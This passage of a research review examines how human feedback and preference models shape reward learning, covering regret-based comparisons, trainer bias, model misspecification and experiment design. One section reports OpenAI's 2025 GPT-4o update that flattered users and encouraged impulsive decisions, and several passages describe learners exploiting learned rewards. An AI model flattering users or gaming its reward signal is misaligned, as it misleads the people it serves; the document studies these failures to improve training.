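People can clearly follow a model when they are shown the relevant number. The evidence for the other interventions is weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests treated individual answers as independent, but ten people who each judge 50 pairs do not provide 500 independent observations. The researchers judged the results in the last column by reading learning curves, without statistical tests. In the new game, the learned reward function was better with regret training, but the answers did not fit the regret model any better, so something other than the training may have caused the improvement.

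Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think regret training failed in the new game because it tired people. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. There was also less room for improvement. Even without training, people's answers in the new game fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward. This extends the 2022 result to a second game, though many of the researchers were the same.

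In the third row, training made people's answers fit the summed-reward model better, but the reward function learned from those answers was worse. An accurate assumption can therefore still lead to poor learning. The researchers attribute this to the model's basic weakness, that different reward functions can explain the same choices.

### Measuring or reshaping?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people turn their goals into answers but not the goals themselves. Their experiments cannot fully test this, because the researchers had taught participants which rewards to use. When people judge a real robot, nobody knows their true rewards, so a designer could not check whether an intervention had clarified their judgement or replaced it.

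Changing the question seems the easiest intervention to defend. The control question, "Which path do you prefer?", is not neutral, because people have to decide for themselves whether to judge the decision or the result. A more precise question removes that ambiguity, as it would in a survey. But designers need to test their wording, because the question aimed at the change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

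Training people to calculate a score goes further, and it suits a task such as delivery, where everyone can agree on the costs. But if the designer already knows the rewards, there is little reason to ask people to choose. If the purpose is to discover what people care about, training them to count only certain things could hide their other preferences. For example, someone might dislike a robot's jerky movements even though no one had listed smoothness as a reward.

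Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking different questions and combining the answers. One question could establish that winning a lottery is better than losing, and another that buying the ticket was a mistake. Treating the wording as part of the data seems better than choosing one wording and assuming it reveals people's real preferences.

### When the higher score looks worse

Cao and colleagues ran a study with a simulated robot arm that had to open a window. Five volunteers used the arrow keys to compare pairs of animations, answering 400 questions in all for a training run. Each clip's summed reward appeared above it, but only as a guide for difficult cases.

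In comparisons like the one Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total score. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. Their study shows that people will overrule a visible score, but it does not report how often this happened overall.

The result does not favour regret over summed reward either. The hand-written reward function depended on how close the arm was to the handle and how far the window had moved. The volunteers may have been adding up rewards of their own, with a penalty for clumsiness, or comparing each movement with the best one they could imagine. Cao and colleagues did not try to distinguish these explanations, and their program still used the Bradley–Terry formula with summed rewards.

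### Regret in language models

For ordinary chatbot training, it usually makes no difference whether preferences are modeled with summed reward or regret. Both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end, so V*(start) is the same for both and V*(end) is zero. The answer with the higher summed reward therefore always has the lower regret. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward showed that the main method of training language models on preferences follows from either assumption.

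The models make different predictions when people judge unfinished work, such as the first half of a proof or a few turns of a long conversation. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, therefore scores each step by regret. Unlike the 2022 model, it also takes account of the program that wrote the text, because a promising start is worth less if that program is unlikely to finish well.

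Kim and colleagues support this view with psychological research on how people imagine alternatives, but they did not test it on people's comparisons. They trained their models on synthetic preferences and on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Other language models judged the results on the general tests. On one of these tests, a four-billion-parameter model trained with RePO had a win rate of 55%, compared with 33% for the standard method, direct preference optimization.

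KTO, a rival method, reached 52% on the same test and beat RePO on another, 64% to 60%. KTO assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and it can learn from individual "good" or "bad" labels instead of pairs. If methods with such different assumptions about people perform about equally well, we cannot tell from their scores which assumption is true.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object to the regret model because people may not know the best policy. They propose a mixed model, in which the score is the summed reward plus the viewer's rough estimate of the reward the learner will get afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way.

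For the dog that walks from A to D, this score is −3 − 1 = −4, ignoring discounting. The dog that ends at A scores −3 − 4 = −7 if the viewer expects it to turn round and go straight home. The gap of 3 gives a prediction of 95%. If the viewer expects that dog to wander for ten steps before taking the four steps home, its score falls to −17 and the prediction is close to 100%. Viewers can therefore give different answers about the same two clips, depending on what they expect the dog to do next.

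This makes sense, but Assmus and colleagues assume the model and evaluate their algorithm on simulated robots and a language model. The closest evidence from people comes from the 2022 delivery study, in which Knox and colleagues also tried a score that added the best possible future return to the summed reward but left out the value of the starting point. Programs that used this score learned no better from people's answers than programs that used regret, and sometimes worse. However, that test used the best policy rather than the one the viewer was watching.

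Designers can also avoid choosing a preference model by asking people to compare whole attempts that start in the same place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used whole attempts to reduce the errors that a wrong preference model causes, although its comparisons came from a simulated trainer. Comparing whole attempts is more work for people, and Assmus and colleagues point out that nobody can easily compare two car journeys that each last for hours.

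### Which problems remain?

None of these studies asked the same people both to rate behaviour and to compare it, so they cannot show that comparisons fit their models better than praise and blame fit theirs. The human evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does in two small games with known rewards.

The comparison format removes some problems. Reaction time no longer matters, and generosity cancels out. Rising expectations also cancel out if the person holds both clips to the same standard. But if viewers also consider what the learner will do next, as Assmus and colleagues assume, their choices still depend on the learner's policy, and old answers can become outdated as the learner improves.

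The learner still has to work out which actions the person was responding to. The clips of the robot arm were 50 steps long, and one key press does not show which of those steps decided the choice. A choice also carries less information than a slider because it does not show how much better one clip was. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of the difference from how consistently people choose, which works only if they make more mistakes on close calls. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random, but neither this allowance nor the formula corrects for consistent mistakes, which are also a problem for Advise.

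Comparisons also have a counterpart to silence, which is an answer that prefers neither clip. Knox and colleagues counted "same" as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell", while Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties. A person who can't tell which clip is better may be confused or distracted, or may have found two different faults that are hard to compare. Discarding the answer treats all these cases alike, as TAMER does when a trainer says nothing.

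## When does a wrong assumption about the trainer harm learning?

Some wrong assumptions only slow the learner down, while others make it more certain of a mistake with every signal. Suppose the dog on the three-by-three grid keeps stepping right from tile B into the garden, and two people take turns training it. The first carelessly presses the wrong button 40% of the time. The second never presses the wrong button by accident, but praises 95% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones to encourage the dog.

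The learner uses Advise and assumes that each label is correct with probability C = 0.6, which is true of the careless trainer but not of the encouraging one. It starts from even odds and receives each trainer's labels in their typical proportions. The table shows the probability it then assigns to the wrong step being the right one. In the last column, the learner knows the encouraging trainer's habits.

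| Labels for the wrong step | Careless trainer, Advise | Encouraging trainer, Advise | Encouraging trainer, habits known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 31% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | Under 0.1% |

The careless trainer's random errors average out. The encouraging trainer gives more useful labels, but Advise gives far too little weight to that trainer's scoldings, so more labels make the mistake worse. The learner can avoid this without knowing the exact rates. If it assumed rates of 90% and 50%, it would still put the probability at about 5% after ten labels.

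A bias can also be harmless. If the encouraging trainer praised only 40% of wrong steps, Advise would assign the same probabilities as it does for the careless trainer and reach the right conclusion. TAMER could learn even from the trainer who praises 60% of wrong steps, because it compares average feedback, which is 0.9 for correct steps and 0.2 for wrong ones.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* derives a similar condition for ratings. Its method learns a reward function that ranks clips by their ratings. Individual ratings can often be out of order, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. If a bias reverses the averages, the method learns the wrong order.

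### More trainers, same bias

Hiring more trainers reduces random error but not a bias they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much each matters. In their model, a learner makes K attempts at a task, and M raters compare each attempt with one by a fixed reference policy. A rater's probability of preferring the learner's attempt can differ from an ideal judge's. For each rater, these differences add up to at most ω over all attempts.

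Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most

√(K/M) + ω.

Suppose there are 10,000 attempts and every rater is off by one percentage point each time, so ω is 100. With one rater, the first term and the bias term are both 100. With 100 raters, the first term falls to 10, but the bias term stays at 100. After a million attempts with one rater, the first term is 1,000 and the bias term is 10,000, so nearly all the shortfall comes from the bias.

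Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the ω term in the worst case. Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to uncertain comparisons. If a learner pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased, the shortfall can grow to about ω√K. In the first example, this is 10,000, which means complete failure on every attempt. These are worst cases, and raters' biases would partly cancel out if they pointed in different directions.

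### Can a small error in the model do great damage?

No model of a trainer is perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for learners that infer the reward a person is pursuing from demonstrations. The usual model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often.

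They first show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded demonstrations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the one the learner infers. This person departs from the model only at, or extremely close to, the recorded actions. These departures hardly affect the person's overall behaviour, but they mislead the learner because it infers the reward only from the recorded actions.

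Their second result gives a condition under which small errors stay small. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla. If both the person and the model satisfy this condition, then on average

(error in the inferred reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

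D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choice probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. The more strongly the condition holds, the larger the constant c. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition, even though it seems natural.

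They then simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed its policy with a near-optimal one to create models of increasing accuracy. More accurate models led to better inferred rewards.

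This test was easier than the problem that designers face. Each model was a mixture of the standard assumption and the imitated behaviour, so the researchers knew which way to adjust it to make it more accurate. The learner also had to infer only one unknown, the position of the landing pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. Two reward functions can be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders, for example if one gives 0.001 for entering the house and the other −0.001. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a very different reward function.

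Suppose the owner's reward rises by γΦ whenever the dog arrives at a certain tile and falls by Φ when it leaves. At the owner's discount factor γ, the gain and the later loss cancel out, so the size of Φ can't be inferred from the owner's choices. If the learner uses a slightly different discount factor, the remainder is the difference between the two factors times Φ. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89 and a Φ of 1,000, the remainder is 10, the same as the programmer's reward for entering the house.

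A slightly wrong assumption about how actions change the state can do similar damage. But a wrong assumption about how noisy the person's choices are does not change the inferred ranking of policies. Similarly, if Advise has no game rewards to weigh against the labels, it favours the same action for any C above 0.5, and the value of C affects only its confidence.

Both papers show that nearly correct models can fail badly, but they differ on how likely this is in practice. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real problems. But the discount-factor example needs a hidden bonus of 1,000 in a task where the house is worth 10, and a designer could reasonably rule that out. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. Neither paper studies praise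 or ratings, but a learner that infers a reward from those signals must also make an assumption about how the reward produces them.

*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that identifying the type of a person's bias is a more practical goal than modeling the person perfectly. In its simulations, a learner that assumed a short-sighted person was noisily rational made very poor inferences. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did much better. Similarly, knowing that the encouraging trainer praises many mistakes is more important than knowing whether they praise 50% or 60% of them.

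A person's choices may not reveal all their preferences, whatever model of the person the algorithm assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning the task. If the algorithm assumes only that the person's choices will eventually be nearly as good as possible, it cannot recover all their preferences, because the person may never show which of two bad actions is worse. Assuming noisy rationality gives a guarantee, but that model requires the person to know the exact value of every action, which a beginner does not.

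An error in the inferred reward also matters more once the learner starts maximising that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training shifts a program towards outputs that were rare or absent in the original data. Suppose the learned reward badly overrates one of a thousand possible answers. A program that picks answers at random will seldom give that answer, but one that maximises the reward will give it every time. The dog that walks in circles to collect praise exploits its trainer in the same way.

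### Do simulated trainers make the same mistakes as people?

Many researchers test their methods on simulated trainers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review that found fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, includes simulated trainers that choose inconsistently, give more weight to the end of a clip, press the wrong button at random, skip questions or call similar clips equal. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five behaviors to ratings of single clips. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) welcome B-Pref as a step forward but point out that it uses neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. A method that works with all five simulated trainers might still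 fail with a person who praises mistakes to be kind.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares simulated and human trainers on seven datasets. The average score was slightly lower with human trainers (75.5) than with simulated ones (78.6), but the difference varied across datasets.

| Dataset | Simulated trainer | Human trainers |
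|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking robot, mixed practice data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking robot, data including expert play | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |

Without the two walking datasets, the averages are 75.2 for the simulated trainer and 75.6 for people, so the difference comes entirely from one kind of robot. It may reflect people's preferences rather than a failure of learning, because the scores use the task's built-in reward, which the simulated trainer also uses to judge clips. If people prefer a steadier walk to a faster one, a robot that learned exactly what they wanted would still score lower.

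The human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* had eight participants, seven of them from computing fields. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. Participants chose their own rating scales, which had 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, whereas a simulated trainer would rate such clips alike. The researchers trained separate reward functions for each participant, using 100 of that participant's ratings per task.

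Programs trained on these ratings performed only slightly worse than programs trained on simulated ratings. The condition on average ratings can explain this. If a participant gives similar clips a 3 one time and a 5 the next, but still rates better clips higher on average, the method can recover the right order.

The study also made it easier for people to agree with the built-in reward. The instructions described good and bad behaviour in each task, and explained, for example, that an arm that stays near the target is better than one that reaches it and leaves. Participants could skip clips they were unsure about. All the clips were recorded in advance, so participants' standards could not rise in response to a learner they were training. The result shows that the method tolerates variable ratings from well-briefed people, but it does not show that the method can correct a bias they share.

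Language models can also simulate people, but they may make the problem look easier than it is. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested methods for inferring a user's taste in writing. The simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made them easier to infer. With real participants, the methods gave no benefit. People often cut passages without rewriting anything, which gives little evidence of the style they would prefer.

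### Turning scores into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* tries to remove a bias from real feedback without modelling its cause. Its data came from an earlier method, GUIDE. Fifty people each gave continuous scores between −1 and 1 during 5 minutes of Bowling and 10 minutes each of the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. GUIDE trained a network to predict these scores so that the program could keep learning after the person left. But if someone's standards rise during a session, the network has to fit different scores for the same behaviour.

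*Pref-GUIDE* compares only scores given close together. It takes windows of ten consecutive scores, each covering five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs within a window. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the behaviour with the higher score wins. The method then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

Suppose someone scores two moves 0.6 and 0.3 early in the session. Later, with higher standards, they score similar moves 0.1 and −0.2. GUIDE's network would learn averages of 0.35 and 0.05, while *Pref-GUIDE* ranks the first move higher both times. A change in standards over several minutes therefore does little harm to *Pref-GUIDE*. But if the trainer dislikes a useful move for the whole session, that move would lose every comparison, and the method cannot correct this. Delayed scores also remain a problem.

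The researchers first tested the method with data from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. Feedback from these people had produced better programs in the earlier study. With their data, *Pref-GUIDE* beat GUIDE in all three games. With data from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so comparing nearby scores was not enough to make up for poor feedback.

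A second version lets the 50 personal reward models vote on each pair. If 40 models rate one clip higher and 10 the other, the learner records a preference of 0.8 instead of a simple win. This version did best with both groups, and in two games it beat a reward function designed by experts. A single model trained on everyone's data did well in Bowling but could not beat voting in the other two games, so the advantage of voting did not come only from having more data. Voting reduces the influence of one person's habits, but not of a bias that most people share.

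### When users' approval became a reward

A deployed chatbot can have millions of trainers who share a bias. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the company's chatbot that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It said that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also contributed in some cases.

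A thumbs-down is still useful because, according to OpenAI, it usually means something went wrong. But if people also tend to approve of flattery, collecting more ratings will only measure that tendency more precisely.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the chatbot. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. A test based on approval is poorly suited to detecting whether a program has learned to seek approval at the expense of quality.

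This case is good evidence that user approval can be a poor substitute for quality. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal itself, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a version of the update trained without that signal. It also does not show that the mistake was treating approval as a reward to be added up over time. A learner that treated a thumbs-up as a label for a correct answer, as Advise does, would also have learned to flatter if flattering answers received more approval. The problem was more likely what users approved of and how much weight their approval received.

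### Three remedies and what they cost

A designer can choose a learner that tolerates many kinds of trainer. The method from the 2026 rating study uses only the order of the ratings, so it works whether a participant's scale has four levels or twelve, but it ignores how much better one level is than the next. Another option, mentioned in the 2026 statistical review, is to penalise behaviour for which the learned reward is unreliable. This makes the learner less likely to exploit an error, but also less likely to try good behaviour that was missing from its data. No learner tolerates every kind of trainer. E-COACH provably converges with three kinds of feedback, but it can still learn to pace for praise instead of entering the house.

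A learner can also estimate each trainer's habits, as I-SABL does with silence. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate a separate C for each trainer. They tested it on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%. The estimates converged to the true values, and the learner improved faster than it did with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer.

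If the learner knows that a trainer is usually wrong, it can reverse the trainer's labels. With a C of 0.2, a "wrong" label is as strong evidence for an action as a "right" label is with a C of 0.8. But when Yamagata and colleagues fixed C at 0.8 for a trainer whose true C was very different, the learner performed much worse.

The learner relied on the game's own rewards to tell good trainers from bad ones. Without those rewards, it could not distinguish someone who is right 80% of the time about one goal from someone who is wrong 80% of the time about the opposite goal, because both give the same labels. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot work out both a person's reward and their biases from one set of behaviour just by looking for the simplest explanation. Designers therefore need outside information, such as questions with known answers.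 They also need enough feedback from each person, whose habits may change while the designers collect it. Lindner and El-Assady want models of trainers to vary by person, situation and time, but accept that this will probably make learning harder.

Designers can also change the interface or train people to give feedback that fits the algorithm's assumptions. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface for comparing groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used each interface for 21 minutes, a sample too small for statistically significant results. Training takes people's time and may change what they express. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues brought people's answers closer to the summed-reward model but learned a worse reward function from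 them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to what the company wants the model to achieve, but it takes longer to measure. It also makes credit assignment harder, because a user who is satisfied after a month has received many answers, and their satisfaction does not show which ones helped.

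## How can an experiment test an assumption about feedback?

An experiment can test an assumption about feedback only in a situation where a rival assumption predicts a different response. Praise for walking through the door does little to help an experimenter choose between TAMER, COACH and Advise, because it fits the assumptions of all three. The 2017 dog experiment was more informative because participants rated the same step after different histories, but it left several gaps that a new experiment could close.

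### From an assumption to a prediction

The experimenter starts by writing each assumption as a formula. To find out whether feedback depends on the learner's policy, three are worth comparing:

- Fixed function: f = H(s, a).
- Advantage: f = Q(s, a) − V(s).
- Fixed standard with credit for improvement: f = H(s, a) + b × I, where I is the improvement on the previous episode (zero if there was none) and b is how much the trainer rewards it.

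The experiment next needs a situation in which the formulas give different results. In the 2017 grid, this happens when the dog's first step is to the left, which begins a passable route but not the fastest. An improving dog takes this step after two episodes of walking across the grass, while a steady dog takes it after two episodes of the same passable route.

Everything else should stay the same. A new experiment could avoid two problems with the 2017 experiment by letting participants watch the first two episodes without rating them, and by not calling any dog "bad". The step to the left would still be new for the improving dog and familiar for the steady one. But it was also new for the 2017 dog that had been taking the best route, and that dog's average rating was negative, so people probably don't praise a step just because it is new.

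Finally, the experimenter decides which results would count against each formula.

| Formula | Improving dog | Steady dog | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | Same as steady | Same as improving | A clear gap between the dogs |
| Advantage | Above zero | Zero | No gap, or a steady rating clearly different from zero |
| Fixed standard with credit | Above the steady dog | Below zero | No gap, or a steady rating that is not below zero |

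A non-significant difference is not enough to conclude that there is no gap, so the experimenter needs a numerical threshold. They could treat gaps under 10 points on the 100-point slider as too small to matter, and accept "no gap" only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10. Publishing these rules before collecting data prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. Hilpert and colleagues preregistered their 2025 questionnaire in this way and published the materials.

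A further comparison could test whether trainers become disappointed with a dog that does not improve. Some participants would see two steady episodes and others six. The advantage stays at zero however many steady episodes there are, but a disappointed trainer's ratings should fall.

### Scripted or real?

A scripted learner shows every participant in a condition the same behaviour. A real learner changes in response to feedback, so if one of two similar trainers presses the wrong button early on, their dogs will soon behave differently. Any later difference in feedback may then be due to the dogs' behaviour rather than to the trainers.

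In their 2026 study of teaching, Hilpert and colleagues object more broadly to live training because people adapt their feedback to compensate for a robot's flaws, so a live experiment can't show how they would otherwise teach. They therefore showed participants recordings and asked what they would do. This method suits a study of people's natural inclinations, but an algorithm has to learn from what trainers actually do, including their adaptations. Hilpert and colleagues also want follow-up studies with a live robot.

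Scripts have a drawback too, because a scripted dog ignores its trainer. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, report from earlier work that people became more frustrated when a program followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. A scripted dog that keeps walking on the grass after three scoldings could frustrate its trainer in the same way, and the experimenter might mistake that frustration for a rising standard.

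A partial script can reduce this problem. The dog could respond to feedback on most steps but take the critical step at a fixed time, whatever the trainer has done. Another option is to use recordings of a real learner, which show natural mistakes and progress but are the same for everyone. A third is to match trainers, as in the second Tetris experiment, where each matched trainer saw an agent whose lapses followed another person's feedback. It makes sense to establish the effect with a script first, then check whether it also appears with a real learner, where it may be smaller or harder to see.

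### Deception and debriefing

Researchers deceive participants if they say the participants are training a dog when its behaviour is already fixed. They also deceive participants in a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person plays the part of the program. Ethics boards generally want to know why an honest version would not work.

Honest instructions might say, "We recorded this dog earlier. Please give the feedback you would give if you were training it." This wording could change the results, though the evidence is mixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. In the first Tetris experiment, however, people who thought they were teaching gave feedback about as often as people who thought they were reviewing a recording. A pilot study could randomly assign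 participants to the honest or the deceptive wording. If the ratings hardly differ, the deception is unnecessary.

Some experiments study the false belief itself. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which one group interacted with an AI system they believed was a person, and another interacted with a person they believed was an AI system. Each condition had 50 new participants. Those who believed the AI system was a person gave the biased answer 50.5% of the time in the first block and 55.3% in the last, so the AI's answers influenced them despite that belief. The same design could show whether people treat a dog and a robot differently when both follow the same script.

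After the last rating, the experimenter should ask whether anything about the dog seemed odd, since participants who guessed that its behavior was scripted may have stopped teaching. The debriefing should wait until after this question. It should explain the script and the reason for it, and tell participants that their feedback did not affect the dog's behavior. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. If the experimenter promised a bonus for the dog's performance, everyone should receive it in full, because nobody could have affected that performance.

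### What to record

The 2017 slider started at "do nothing", which counted as zero. Participants would have left it there whether they deliberately stayed silent, could not decide or had stopped paying attention. The advantage formula predicts zero for the steady dog, so careless participants would seem to confirm it. A separate "no feedback" button would distinguish a choice from a missing response. People may also differ in what they consider neutral, so the experiment should include a few steps whose quality is obvious for comparison.

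An experiment on what silence means has to let participants stay silent, and should occasionally check that they are still watching. An experiment on how strongly people respond can avoid gaps in the data by asking for a rating after every step. However, requiring ratings also prevents people from using a reward-focused or punishment-focused strategy, so the results may not apply to trainers who are free to stay silent.

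In an online experiment, the recorded delay between an event and a key press includes the time data takes to travel over the internet. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending every possible next image to the participant's computer in advance. That computer records when an image appears and when the participant responds, so a slow connection does not inflate the measured reaction time.

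Excluding participants who fail a comprehension check can undo random assignment if the treatment affects who passes. In the experiment that trained people to follow a preference model, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested participants' understanding after they had given their preferences, and removed 19 of the 49.

| Condition | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 9 of 19 | 47% |
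| Trained to use summed reward | 9 of 19 | 47% |
| Trained to use regret | 1 of 11 | 9% |

The control group lost nearly half of its participants, presumably the more confused ones, while the regret group lost almost none. The regret training may have taught people the game better, or the difference may be partly chance. An experimenter can avoid this imbalance by testing understanding before assigning people to conditions.

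The researchers also chose the pass mark by looking at the distribution of scores, and removed anyone who preferred a clip that ended with hitting a sheep over one that did not. Nearly everyone would call that preference a mistake, but a similar rule in the dog experiment might exclude anyone who praises a step onto the grass, including trainers who do so to encourage a struggling learner.

If participants do not notice that the dog has improved, their ratings cannot show whether improvement matters to them. In 2025, Hilpert and colleagues checked whether participants noticed a robot's progress by asking them to estimate it. They also asked what participants believed about the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning. The dog experiment should ask these questions after the critical rating, because asking about progress first would encourage people to reward it.

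The wording of questions also matters. In an earlier interview study, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and later suspected that the word had encouraged people to see the agent as human. For the larger study they dropped the word and replaced the game's elf with a cone-shaped robot.

**Workload and frustration.** Krening and Feigh point out that a simulated trainer never gets annoyed, so tests with simulated trainers cannot show whether people will tolerate an algorithm. They had each participant train two agents by voice and report on both experiences. One agent took advice about what to do next and followed it for a while, and the other used the method behind Advise. The first agent earned more reward and frustrated participants less. The study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* measured mental effort with a standard questionnaire, the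 NASA Task Load Index, but the first three participants did not complete it because the researchers added it partway through.

Measuring an agent's performance is a poor substitute for asking people what they think of it. Carvalho and colleagues describe a cooking game in which participants preferred the artificial partner that bumped into them less often, even though the other completed more rounds successfully.

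An open question at the end of the experiment, such as "How did you decide what feedback to give?", can reveal reasons that ratings would not show. Hilpert and colleagues (2026) found that some people judged the robot against its own past or expected behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and others against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). The first kind of remark corresponds closely to a policy-dependent standard, and the second to a fixed one. Two people who do not know which dog each participant saw could classify the answers, and the experimenter could then check whether the participants who mentioned improvement were the ones who rewarded it.

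### When the instructions produce the result

Participants asked to "tell the dog how much better it is doing" will give feedback that depends on the dog's past, while those asked to "mark each step right or wrong" will probably apply a fixed standard. Neither result would show much about how people give feedback when nobody tells them how.

To teach people to judge by summed reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected their practice answers and told them not to choose a path because the van looked likely to score more later. This was legitimate because the researchers wanted to change people's answers. In an experiment meant to discover how people judge, the same instruction would have determined the result.

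The wording of instructions can affect the feedback people give. Chuang and colleagues note that both children and adults provide different information when asked to teach than when asked only to convey something, so "train this dog" and "rate this dog" may be different tasks. The experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) used neutral instructions that avoided evaluative language. In one of them, participants predicted a program's choices without learning whether they were right, because the researchers did not want to impose their own model on them.

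People may understand even neutral instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people interpreted identical questions differently or made up an opinion on the spot. For the dog experiment, a reasonable instruction would be "After each step, give the dog any feedback you like, or none", followed at the end by a question about what the participant meant by praise. If the experimenter suspects that the wording affects the result, the best check is to use two wordings and see whether the gap between the dogs appears with both.

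### Why an average can describe nobody

Suppose ten trainers each give full praise for every correct step and then stop completely, one after the first day, another after the second, and so on. Their average praise falls each day by a tenth of its starting level. This decline looks like the gradual fading that the advantage formula predicts, although no trainer faded their praise gradually.

To find out what individuals do, an experimenter can fit the competing formulas to each person's ratings separately. One formula covers two of the candidates:

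f = c + k[Q(s, a) − wV(s)].

Here c is the rating the person treats as neutral, and k converts reward into points on the slider. If w is 0, the person's feedback depends only on the action value, and if w is 1, it follows the advantage.

In the 2017 grid, going up from the start has an action value of 6.6 and going left has 5.3. If a participant rates going up 13 points higher than going left for the same dog, k is 13/1.3 = 10. The state value is 0.5 for the improving dog, which used to cross the grass, and 5.3 for the steady one, a difference of 4.8. If the same participant rates the step to the left 24 points higher for the improving dog, then 10 × w × 4.8 = 24, so w is 0.5 and this person's ratings fall halfway between the two theories. Real ratings are noisy, so each participant would have to rate many steps by several dogs. The experimenter should then check which value of w best predicts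 ratings left out of the fitting.

Few participants will have the patience to provide that much data. A multilevel model makes better use of short sessions by estimating the average and the differences between people together:

rating = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × improving + error.

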